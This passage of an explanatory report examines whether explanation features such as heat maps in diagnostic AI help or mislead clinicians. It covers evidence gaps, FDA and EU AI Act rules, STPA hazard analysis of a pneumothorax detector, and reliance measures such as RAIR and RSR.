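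Nobody knows how large the real correction should be. Babakov and colleagues found that none of the 42 papers they reviewed had been pre-registered, meaning that no researchers had publicly recorded their plans before starting, so there is no list of planned studies to compare with the published ones. Gambetti and colleagues included only papers from leading journals and conferences, which may favour clear positive findings. The bias may be weaker or even reversed for findings about safety, because evidence that explanations cause errors is striking enough to attract publication.

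Small samples also distort the results. With 10 clinicians, a real but modest improvement will usually fail to reach statistical significance, and the studies that do reach it tend to be those where chance exaggerated the effect. Even if the published studies are right about the direction of the effect, they probably overstate its size.

### Why researchers have measured so little

Asking clinicians what they think of an explanation takes less work than measuring how it changes their decisions. A researcher can collect ratings with some outputs and a questionnaire, but measuring decisions requires cases with confirmed diagnoses, at least two versions of the display, and a way to keep clinicians from remembering cases they see twice. This difference may explain why many studies collected only opinions. In 24 of the 42 papers surveyed by Babakov and colleagues, clinicians judged the system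 but made no decision about a patient, and only 17% of all questions and tasks relied on observing what participants did. Of the 51 imaging studies, 21 went no further than expert inspection or a survey of perceptions.

None of the reviews compares budgets, so the role of cost is an inference, though a safe one. Ratings also tend to make the product look better than it is. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they understood the AI's outputs better than a comprehension test showed. A developer who relies on ratings therefore spends less and gets a more favourable result.

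Clinicians' time is the second constraint. Babakov and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed had at most 10 participants, who typically saw at most 10 cases each. They attribute this to clinicians' workload. Only a handful of the 42 papers say whether or how participants were compensated. Many clinicians do take part when the task is short, as in the survey of 295 physicians, so the shortage seems to be in hours per clinician. In one of the better imaging studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions, for a total of 2,625 readings. Few research groups can ask for that much work, and detecting a small effect takes even more participants, as calculated in the later section on designing an experiment.

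That neurosurgery study also shows how the wrong comparison can mislead. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map added. Researchers who compared only the first and last conditions would have reported a gain of 6.0 percentage points from "explainable AI", although 5.2 of those points came from the prediction. The heat map accounted for the remaining 0.8, which was not statistically significant.

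Most studies lack the middle condition, in which clinicians use the AI without an explanation. Of the papers that Babakov and colleagues surveyed, 16 assessed an explanation without comparing it to an alternative, and 14 compared clinicians using explainable AI with clinicians working unaided. Their breakdown of results lists only two that compared the same AI with and without an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues accepted "no XAI or no AI" as the baseline for decision-making, and they cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as one of their positive results. Some unknown part of their 23 out of 34 is therefore the effect of having AI at all.

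Researchers have understandable reasons for this choice. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system wants to know whether its doctors do better with the whole package. Adding a third condition also increases the reading time by half, and clinicians' hours are already scarce. But the result doesn't help someone who already has the AI decide what to display beside its output.

Even a study with the right comparison can miss over-reliance if the AI makes too few mistakes in it. If an AI is right on 90% of cases and an experiment uses 10 cases drawn at random, there is a 35% chance that the AI makes no mistakes. On average it makes one. If 10 clinicians read the same 10 cases, the researcher then has 10 decisions about a single wrong finding, and learns more about that case than about the display.

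Average accuracy can hide the harm an explanation does when the model is wrong. The hypothetical readers described earlier accept 80% of flags without a heat map and 90% with one. If nine in ten flags are right, they make more correct decisions overall with the heat map, but they catch only 1 in 10 wrong flags instead of 2. To detect that drop, a researcher has to include enough wrong flags and analyse them separately. Several of the imaging studies with mixed results did this and found that explanations improved accuracy when the model was correct and lowered it when the model was wrong.

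Developers may also see little reason to test one display against another. If a system with a heat map already does better than unaided readers, adding a condition without the heat map can only weaken the case for a feature that customers like. This is the least well documented of the causes, and there is no direct evidence on what companies test privately. The published record suggests that academic developers do compare explanations when they have a new method to promote. Ten papers in the survey by Babakov and colleagues compared a new technique, introduced in the same paper, with existing ones. Of the nine whose results appear in the breakdown, seven reported a positive effect, the highest share for any kind of comparison with more than two papers. Independent comparisons in a single clinical setting are rare, and Ud Din and colleagues single out prostate MRI, with three studies, as the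 notable exception.

Developers often involve clinicians too late for them to ask for anything different. Developers gathered clinicians' views before building the system in only 12 of the 31 evaluations covered by Gambetti and colleagues. For a scoping review, Dusseljee-Peute and others searched three databases for studies that involved hospital staff or other end users in designing explainable decision support, and found 11. Publication habits may keep developers and clinicians apart, since only 12 of the 51 imaging studies appeared in journals written mainly for practising clinicians.

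### What the rules require

Ud Din and colleagues observe that regulators increasingly demand explainability as a safety measure. If the rules require only that an explanation be present, a developer can comply without finding out whether it helps. This would also help explain why so little has been measured, and the legal texts partly support it.

In the United States, an explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a product. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

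The FDA's guidance on this provision, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, how its logic works, and which data they used to develop and validate it. The revision loosened other parts of the test. For example, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software just because it offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a developer does not have to show that clinicians actually review the basis for a recommendation, or that they reject more wrong advice when they do.

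This gives makers of risk scores and written recommendations a strong incentive to include an explanation but only a weak incentive to study it. It doesn't affect the pneumothorax detector, which is a device regardless of what it displays because it analyses an image.

In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA asks manufacturers to test devices with users if using them incorrectly could cause serious harm. At least 15 representative users from each distinct group carry out the critical tasks under realistic conditions. The manufacturer observes their errors and near-misses and asks what caused them. Such a test could reveal over-reliance if the manufacturer listed "reject a false pneumothorax alert" as a critical task. But 15 radiologists, though enough to discover that a display is confusing, are too few to estimate how often it misleads. The FDA also does not ask for a comparison group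 that works without the explanation.

The FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology describes controlled experiments in which radiologists read images with and without the device. A company that follows this guidance will have good evidence about the product as a whole, but no evidence about the effect of its heat map, because the experiments don't compare the device with and without that feature.

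In the United States, by contrast, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule on predictive tools supplied as part of certified health records software. The rule, which took effect for developers in 2025, required them to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including its purpose, the data behind it, uses to avoid, and measures of its validity and fairness. These attributes describe the model in general and do not explain its advice about a particular patient. They come close to what Blackman and Veerapen say clinicians need, which is to know whom the developers trained and tested the model on. None of the 31 concerns how the tool's display affects decisions. In December 2025 the department proposed to remove the requirement.

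The European Union's AI Act classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk, because medical device law usually requires an outside body to approve such software. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording does not require every system to have an explanation feature.

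Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. But people who are aware of the bias can still over-rely on the system, and the article neither sets a limit on over-reliance nor prescribes an experiment to measure it. The Act's general risk-management duties include testing, so a strict assessor could ask for evidence on over-reliance, while a lenient one could accept a warning in the manual.

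These duties do not yet apply. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is meant for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The rules can explain only part of the shortage, because most of the studies in these reviews came out before any of the European duties were due to apply, and many tested prototypes that nobody was trying to bring to market. The academics who ran them measured little because of cost, time and the choice of comparison. The rules matter more for commercial products, since a company preparing for approval already has to recruit clinicians and show them its display. Adding some cases where the AI is wrong and a version without the explanation would cost far less at that point than a separate study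 later, but none of these rules expressly requires it.

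## From a hazard to a design choice that can be tested

A company testing an explanation feature on clinicians has to decide which of the AI's errors to include and which part of the display to change. A safety analysis can guide both decisions. The analyst starts from harm to a patient and works backwards, through what the clinician did and believed, to part of the display.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, suits this task because it covers accidents in which nothing has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked harder and for longer. The cause was missing feedback, which stronger pedals would not have fixed. Similarly,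 a heat map can work as designed, be read by a competent radiologist, and still contribute to a missed pneumothorax.

### STPA step by step

Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the pneumothorax detector, these include harm to a patient from an untreated pneumothorax, harm from an unnecessary chest tube, and wasted radiolog
time.

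They then list hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, such as "a patient has a pneumothorax and the signed report says there is none". Many such patients are unharmed because a small pneumothorax can heal by itself, but a patient who is then put on a ventilator can die. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the report must mention any pneumothorax the film shows. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes, such as "operator is distracted", as hazards, because analysts who start from one cause tend to overlook the others.

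The next step is to draw a diagram called the control structure, which shows a controller acting on a process and receiving feedback about it. The controller acts according to its decision rules and its process model, which for a person means her beliefs about the situation. Here the radiologist is a controller who signs reports, calls the surgeon and orders further films, and the process is the patient's care. Her feedback includes the film, the clinical notes, and the AI's finding with its heat map. An explanation feature is part of this feedback, so it can help or harm the patient only through what the radiologist believes and does.

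The AI can also become a controller. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a planned alert for sepsis in premature babies. A clinician makes the final decision, but if the hospital requires physicians to use the alert, the alert constrains their choices and belongs higher in the diagram.

Analysts then examine each control action for ways in which it could be unsafe. According to Leveson and Thomas there are exactly four:

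- The action is missing: the radiologist does not report a pneumothorax that the film shows.
- The action is harmful: she reports a pneumothorax where there is only a fold of skin.
- The timing or order is wrong: she reports a large pneumothorax an hour too late.
- The duration is wrong: she stops searching the film before she has looked at all of it.

Each entry must name the real circumstances that make the action unsafe, as in "She signs a negative report when the film shows a pneumothorax." "She signs because she trusts the AI" gives a cause instead, and causes belong in the last step.

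In that step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a safe one might fail to take effect (for example, nobody on the ward opens a correct report). Many scenarios involve a false belief, and the handbook lists four ways feedback can cause one. All four apply to heat maps. The map may misrepresent the model. It may be faithful, but the radiologist may assume that the uncoloured lung is healthy. It may load after she has signed her report. Or the display may lack information she needs, such as a warning that the film is too dark for the model.

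Rismani and colleagues add scenarios in which the model changes after deployment. A retrained detector may highlight different regions, so a display that was safe with the old version needs to be checked again.

Analysts derive requirements from the scenarios, which Leveson and Thomas say can also be used to create test cases. The quality of the result depends on whether the analysts think of the right scenarios. Although the four types of unsafe action may be exhaustive, a list of scenarios isn't guaranteed to be. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

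### Safety guidelines for computer-aided diagnosis

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to derive design advice for explanation features. They set aside faults in the data and the algorithm and analysed only what happens between clinician and software. They named five hazards:

- The clinician relies too heavily on the system.
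- The clinician is averse to algorithms and rejects sound advice.
- The system's explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
- Communication between clinician and system breaks down.
- The clinician's understanding does not match the system's output.

They derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios from five control actions, then condensed the results into six guidelines. They also built a prototype display for skin lesions to show how a designer could follow the guidelines.

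| Guideline | Features in the prototype |
|---|---|
| Make explanations clear and clinically relevant | Structured panels; a summary written by a language model |
| Show the system's status and reliability | Progress indicator; confidence score |
| Offer further explanation on request | Explanation buttons; interactive queries |
| Encourage calibrated trust and reflection | Prompts to reflect; reminders to verify |
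| Keep explanations consistent and mark discrepancies | Score for agreement between explanation methods |
| Limit mental effort | Simple layout; details revealed in stages; patient data alongside |

By the handbook's criteria, the first two hazards are causes of hazards. Inverting the first gives the constraint that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system, which doesn't help a designer decide what to build. If the analysis had started from "a patient with melanoma receives a benign diagnosis", over-reliance would have appeared later as one of several causes, each tied to particular circumstances. The fifth constraint, that the clinician's understanding must align with the system's outputs, is also risky as worded, because a clinician who agrees with a wrong diagnosis would satisfy it. Hagiwara and colleagues presumably mean that the clinician should understand what the output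 means.

The paper's "explainability validation" compared explanation methods with one another. The researchers used 40 test images of moles and melanomas and a classifier built on AlexNet, a network design from 2012. For each image they made one heat map with Grad-CAM and another with integrated gradients, converted both to highlighted and unhighlighted areas, and divided the area that both maps highlighted by the area that at least one did. A score of 1 means the highlighted areas are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. They also compared two methods that score clinical concepts instead of pixels, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores have the same proportions.

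The heat maps had a mean overlap of 0.13, and the concept scores had a mean similarity of 0.70. Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that disagreement between methods can flag potentially unreliable explanations, and they treat scores of 0.4 or below as low agreement. Given the heat maps' mean of 0.13 and reported variance of 0.01, more than four in five images must score below 0.4, whatever the shape of the distribution. A heat-map warning set at this level would appear on nearly every image, so clinicians could not use it to decide which ones need a second look.

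The low overlap may also be weak evidence about the classifier. Grad-CAM's blobs would differ from the pixel-by-pixel scores of integrated gradients even if the model's reasoning were simple and sound. Hagiwara and colleagues reject the idea that disagreement is merely a technical artefact, citing a manual inspection in which low-agreement images often had ambiguous or complex patterns. But they do not report whether agreement was lower on the images the classifier got wrong, which would link the score to diagnostic errors.

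Their own example fits the idea poorly. The classifier calls a harmless but atypical mole a melanoma with high confidence, and the clinician looks again because the overlap is 0.363. That is low by their threshold but nearly three times the average for the test images. If the score measured reliability, this mistake would count as one of the more reliable outputs.

The clinician in the example is imaginary, and the authors acknowledge that they did not measure any real clinician's behaviour. They plan user studies. They also concede that explanation methods can agree because they all reflect the same faulty model, and that clinicians may over-rely on the short written summary without checking the explanations underneath. Because the summary is meant to prevent misunderstanding but could introduce this new risk, the prototype needs its own STPA.

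### HAZOP and assurance cases

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, starts from how a system is meant to behave. A team applies guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each flow in the design to find deviations, then works out their causes and consequences. With the heat map, this quickly produces useful cases: no map appears, the map arrives after the report, or the screen shows the previous patient's map. A map that appears exactly as specified and still misleads the radiologist is easier to miss, because nothing has deviated from the design. To find that case, the team would have to apply the guide words to the radiologist's attention as well.

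Hagiwara and colleagues rate HAZOP as "moderate" and STPA as "explicit" in how they model interaction between people and AI. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Both judgments are weak evidence because they come from people who developed STPA or had chosen to use it. A team can also use both methods. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) combines STPA with SHARD, a version of HAZOP adapted for software.

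An assurance case serves a different purpose. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each. Jia, Verrill and colleagues, in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, provide a clinical example. For the pneumothorax detector, the main claim might be that introducing the software does not increase the number of missed pneumothoraces at a given hospital. That would rest on at least three smaller claims:

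- The AI finds enough of the pneumothoraces on the hospital's own films.
- Radiologists catch enough of those that the AI misses.
- Staff will notice if either of these changes after an update.

Test results for the model can support only the first of these claims. A document showing that the display follows the six guidelines supports none of them, because the second claim is about what radiologists do. Writing out the argument reveals such a gap, provided that reviewers check what kind of evidence supports each claim. They may otherwise mistake expert opinion for data when it is presented in a neat diagram.

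### From a false "no pneumothorax" to a prediction

Suppose a film shows a small pneumothorax, the AI reports "no pneumothorax", and the radiologist signs a negative report. The hazard, in everyday terms, is that she accepts false reassurance. Her acceptance is an unsafe control action in STPA, which the analyst has to explain.

One possible explanation is how software colours heat maps. Programs commonly rescale each map to give its highest value the brightest colour, so even a film with almost no evidence of disease has a bright spot somewhere. On this film, the edge of the collapsed lung is a thin line at the top left, but the bright spot lies over the heart. The radiologist checks the heart, finds nothing wrong, and takes less care over the rest.

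The resulting constraint is that when the AI reports no pneumothorax, the display must not draw attention away from lung the radiologist has yet to examine. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, because that hides the alternatives. The designer could use a fixed colour scale, so that weak evidence stays pale, or show no heat map on negative findings. Hiding the map is simpler, so it makes a good first test.

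The prediction is that hiding the map will lead radiologists to miss fewer pneumothoraces on seeded false negatives (films that researchers include because the AI wrongly calls them clear). The prediction also needs to include the added reading time, because a radiologist without a bright spot to guide her may search for longer. Suppose the AI calls 9,000 films negative, 20 of them wrongly. If hiding the map reduces the miss rate on those 20 from 40% to 30%, radiologists miss six instead of eight. If it also adds five seconds to each film the AI calls negative, reading takes 12.5 hours longer in total, or a little over six hours for each additional pneumothorax found. These figures are invented, but a team that writes down its own before the experiment cannot later call any small improvement a success.

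If the explanation about attention is right, hiding the map should help most on films where the bright spot lies far from the pneumothorax, and very little where the two coincide. If hiding it helps equally on both kinds of film, something else is probably responsible.

Hiding the map could also remove a useful warning, because a bright spot over the heart might have alerted the radiologist that the model had not used the edge of the lung. And if colour appears only with positive findings, she may learn to read a plain screen as a sign that all is well.

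The nearest measured parallel is *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with the UK medicines regulator. Eight clinicians judged the heart attack risk of ten synthetic patients, first alone and then with the AI's answer, its confidence and a feature attribution. They initially disagreed with the AI on six patients and switched to its answer on five. Accuracy improved overall, but the clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis on one high-risk patient because the AI classified the patient as low risk. Its explanation highlighted the absence of angina, atrial fibrillation and kidney disease.

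This was a harmful reversal, a change from a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. It followed a false negative that came with a plausible explanation. The pilot shows that this unsafe action can happen, but not whether hiding the explanation would prevent it, because the case involved a single patient and every clinician saw the explanation. "Low risk" on its own might have had the same effect.

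The same reasoning produces a chain for each of the four types of unsafe action.

| Unsafe action | Scenario | Design choice | Prediction and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: she does not report a pneumothorax that the AI also missed | The heat map draws her eye elsewhere | Show no heat map on negative findings | Fewer misses on seeded false negatives; longer reading of negative films |
| Harmful: she reports a pneumothorax that is a fold of skin | The map covers the fold and makes it look like the edge of a lung | Show a confirmed skin fold beside the map for comparison | Fewer false alarms accepted; some true findings rejected |
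| Late: she delays an urgent call | She studies the explanation before acting | Show the alert first and the explanation on request | Faster calls; perhaps more false alarms passed on |
| Stopped too soon: she ends her search early | The highlighted pneumothorax satisfies her, and she misses a broken rib | Ask her to confirm that she has searched the whole film | Fewer missed second findings; extra seconds on every positive film |

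### What the analysis leaves open

All four chains are hypotheses about behaviour. STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst records what could happen without estimating how often. A scenario that affects one radiologist in a thousand is listed the same way as one that affects half of them. Analysts can also construct plausible scenarios in either direction. For example, there are two ways hiding the map might backfire.

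Agreement among experts does not show whether a guideline improves diagnosis. Ten radiologists may agree that explanations should be clear and consistent, but a guideline based on their opinions may have no effect on missed disease or may increase it. Alattal and colleagues, with input from regulators, clinicians and data scientists, conclude that explanation methods are crucial for the safety of medical AI, but their pilot could not test this conclusion.

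Broad guidelines are also hard to refute. A designer could satisfy "keep explanations consistent and mark discrepancies" by showing two heat maps with an agreement score, or only one map so that no discrepancy can arise. These displays might have opposite effects, and neither result would count against the guideline, so an experiment can test only the specific design choice.

Researchers need the analysis before they run experiments because there are too many possible displays to test. Ten features that a designer can switch on or off give 1,024 combinations, far more than the small groups of clinicians in most studies could compare. Researchers also need the analysis to choose the right cases. For example, a study whose only seeded errors were false alarms could not show how hiding heat maps on negative films affects radiologists' decisions, however many radiologists took part.

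STPA does not rank scenarios by likelihood, so a team with 22 of them has to decide where to start using other information, such as the AI's error rates on local films, incident reports and the severity of each loss. For the pneumothorax detector, this information favours starting with the false negative. A surgeon will usually examine the patient before inserting a tube in response to a false alarm, but if the software and the radiologist both miss a pneumothorax, there may be no later check to catch it.

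## Choosing what to measure

A team that plans to hide the heat map on negative films has to decide beforehand what would count as an improvement. Ratings of how much clinicians trust the system are the easiest data to collect, but they are a poor outcome for a safety study because clinicians can come to trust an AI more while catching fewer of its mistakes.

### Why trust ratings mislead

Researchers ask about trust in very different ways. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected questionnaire items, including one about whether the clinician trusts AI at all and another about whether she trusted the AI to grade injuries correctly. In a third, she agrees or disagrees with "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". Because that statement gives the interpretations as the reason for trust, only a system with an explanation feature can score well on it.

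Trust may also depend more on how someone describes a system than on how well it works. If so, a developer could gain more trust by advertising an explanation feature than by advertising fewer errors.

Two small surveys give some reason to doubt this. In *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 41 healthcare professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on their trust. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each judged one of three AI scenarios. They rated the AI in one scenario as less explainable than the other two, but not as significantly less trustworthy, though a study of that size could detect only large differences. As for the rankings, a clinician may sincerely put validation first and still respond more strongly to a promised explanation.

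Even a reliable trust score would be a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Following advice is also good only when the advice is right. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations raised average trust among the 128 participants from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5, but that increase could have come with better or worse decisions.

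*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an explanation can change people's decisions with little effect on their trust in the AI. In its experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Half also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. Trust was almost the same in the two groups (4.40 with the highlighted words and 4.45 without, on a seven-point scale). But participants who had first been wrong adopted the AI's correct answer in 38.9% of cases with the highlighting and 29.6% without it, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Participants who trusted the AI more adopted more of its right answers but also resisted fewer of its wrong ones, so a rise in trust is neither good nor bad in itself.

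### Measures of individual decisions

To measure reliance as behaviour, a researcher records the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the clinician's final answer, and compares all three with the true diagnosis. If the clinician and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use only the cases where they disagree. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the AI was right and the clinician was first wrong:

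$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{decisions changed to the AI's right answer}}{\text{decisions where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{decisions where the clinician kept her right answer}}{\text{decisions where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

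Both would ideally be 100%. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

A study needs both numbers because an explanation can improve one at the expense of the other. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an online experiment with 126 people classifying images, explanations shown with confidence scores raised self-reliance and lowered AI reliance. Combining the two numbers can hide this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who published only the overall score could wrongly present the explanations as a safeguard against AI errors.

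Researchers can report harmful reversals as a count or as a share of all decisions that were initially right. Most happen when the AI is wrong, but some happen when it is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 harmful reversals in a study of 46 physicians, including six when the AI was right.

The share of AI errors that clinicians stop is the number of cases with wrong advice and a right final decision, divided by all cases with wrong advice. Unlike RSR, it includes cases that the clinician would have got wrong without the advice. A hospital will often care more about this figure, because it shows how many of the AI's errors the clinician fails to stop. But it depends on the clinician's skill as well as the display, so the explanation is not necessarily the cause of a low share.

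*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also defines two simpler measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, so they can't show whether a display is safe.

Confidence matters because a radiologist who is wrong but unsure may order another film, while one who is wrong and certain will sign the report. To check whether confidence matches correctness, researchers ask for a percentage with each decision and group the decisions by the answer. If a radiologist says "90%" on 50 films and is right on 35 of them, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Averaging the gaps over all groups gives the calibration error,

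$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b\rvert ,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ decisions, $a_b$ is the share that were right and $c_b$ is the average confidence. A reader who says "80%" on every film and is right on 80% of them has a calibration error of zero, even though her confidence is no help in finding her mistakes. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), penalises that as well. The seven-point confidence scale that Schemmer and colleagues used can show a change in confidence, but not whether the confidence was justified.

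Decision time runs from when the case appears to when the clinician commits to an answer, including any time spent on the explanation. The median gives the time for a typical case, and the slowest tenth shows whether the display sometimes causes long delays. Studies should also report times separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. If an explanation saves time mainly on cases where the AI is wrong, clinicians are probably accepting its errors without checking.

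### Two interfaces with the same accuracy

In an invented example, radiologists make 400 yes-or-no decisions about pneumothorax, first alone and then with the AI's advice. On their own, the radiologist and the AI are both right in 240 decisions, only the AI is right in 80, only the radiologist is right in 40, and neither is right in 40. The radiologists are therefore right 280 times (70%) without advice, and the AI is right 320 times (80%).

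Two interfaces show the same advice with different explanations. Interface A has a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 80%, and interface B has a RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 50%. Suppose radiologists never change an answer when the AI agrees with them.

| Outcome | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's errors corrected (RAIR) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
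| Right final decisions | 320 of 400 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Harmful reversals | 8 | 20 |
| Radiologist's errors left uncorrected | 32 | 20 |
| AI errors stopped | 32 of 80 (40%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Final decisions that match the AI | 336 of 400 (84%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |

The interfaces would look equal in a study that reported only accuracy, and B would look better in one that reported only agreement with the AI, even though B causes two and a half times as many harmful reversals.

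Neither interface does better than the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a team that outperforms both the person and the AI. When the AI is the more accurate of the two, this requires

$$\text{RSR} \times N_{C} > (1-\text{RAIR}) \times N_{AI},$$

where $N_C$ is the number of cases that only the clinician first gets right and $N_{AI}$ the number that only the AI gets right. In other words, the clinician has to rescue more cases from wrong advice than she loses by rejecting right advice. With interface A she rescues 32 and loses 32, and with B she rescues 20 and loses 20.

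The tie between A and B depends on the mix of cases. A keeps an extra 30% of the cases that only the radiologist gets right, and B gains an extra 15% of those that only the AI gets right. A is more accurate whenever $N_C$ is more than half of $N_{AI}$, and here it is exactly half. Suppose that in every 1,000 decisions at a real hospital, only the AI is right in 60 and only the radiologist is right in 20. If RAIR and RSR stay the same, B produces 55 right decisions on these 80 cases and A produces 52. A study with many seeded errors will usually have a larger $N_C$ than the hospital does, so the interface that is more accurate in the study may be less accurate at the hospital. Researchers can correct for this by applying the measured RAIR and RSR to the hospital's mix of cases. The correction assumes that radiologists react to wrong advice the same way when it is rare as they do in the study.

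### Objections to RAIR and RSR

Both measures require a person's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, and asking for it may change how much the person relies on that advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already worked through a case is better prepared to judge the advice, which may reduce over-reliance. They also note that people may become attached to their first answer, and suggest this could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. One remedy they propose is to predict each first answer with a model built from unaided decisions, instead of asking for it.

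A simpler remedy is to have a separate group read the same films without AI. In the example, radiologists working alone are right on 40 of the 80 films that the AI gets wrong, while those using interface A are right on 32 and those using B on 20. This gives net losses of 8 and 20 without the need to collect first answers. But gains and losses can cancel out. If an explanation caused 20 harmful reversals but also helped radiologists catch 12 AI errors that they would have made themselves, the comparison would show a loss of only 8.

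Chance is the other main difficulty. If a radiologist and an AI each call 90% of films clear, they will agree on 82% of them even if their answers are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). RAIR and RSR avoid this by leaving out cases where the clinician and the AI initially agree, but chance affects them too. A clinician who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin will have a RAIR and an RSR of about 50%. One who switches to the AI's answer in a random 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. A clinician with no ability to tell right advice from wrong will have scores that add up to about 100%, however often they switch, so only the excess over 100% is evidence of that ability.

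In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no highlighted words switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of disagreements when it was right (the RAIR) and 28.1% when it was wrong (100% minus the RSR of 71.9%), so they could hardly distinguish right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless interpret the RSR as a sign that these participants could identify wrong advice. With the highlighting, the rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, so the gap widened modestly, from 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points. In the invented example, the gap is 40 points for interface A and 25 for B.

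Some clinicians will also change their minds on a second look, whatever the advice. On a yes-or-no question, clinicians who disagree with the AI and then change their answer always switch to the AI's answer, so the change counts as reliance. If 10% of answers would change anyway, showing clinicians a blank screen instead of advice would produce a RAIR of 10% and an RSR of 90%. A group that answers twice without advice shows how often answers change anyway. These changes matter less when comparing two interfaces, since they affect the scores of both.

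### Comparing clinicians with the best achievable decisions

Judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right can also be unfair to the clinician. If an AI is right on nine out of ten films of a certain kind, it is sensible to follow it on all of them. The clinician who does so is unlucky on the tenth film, but RSR counts it as over-reliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual definition, which counts accepting wrong advice as following the AI too much, leads to contradictions. A person who does better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, seems to follow the AI too little. Yet in several experiments with this result, most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the person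 and the AI disagree. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always chooses the answer with the best expected outcome.

Their method uses three reference scores. The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The benchmark, $R$, is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who can choose between the two answers on each case. The third, $R^m$, is the ideal decision-maker's score if she must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. If the participants score $B$, their shortfall splits into two parts:

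$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}.$$

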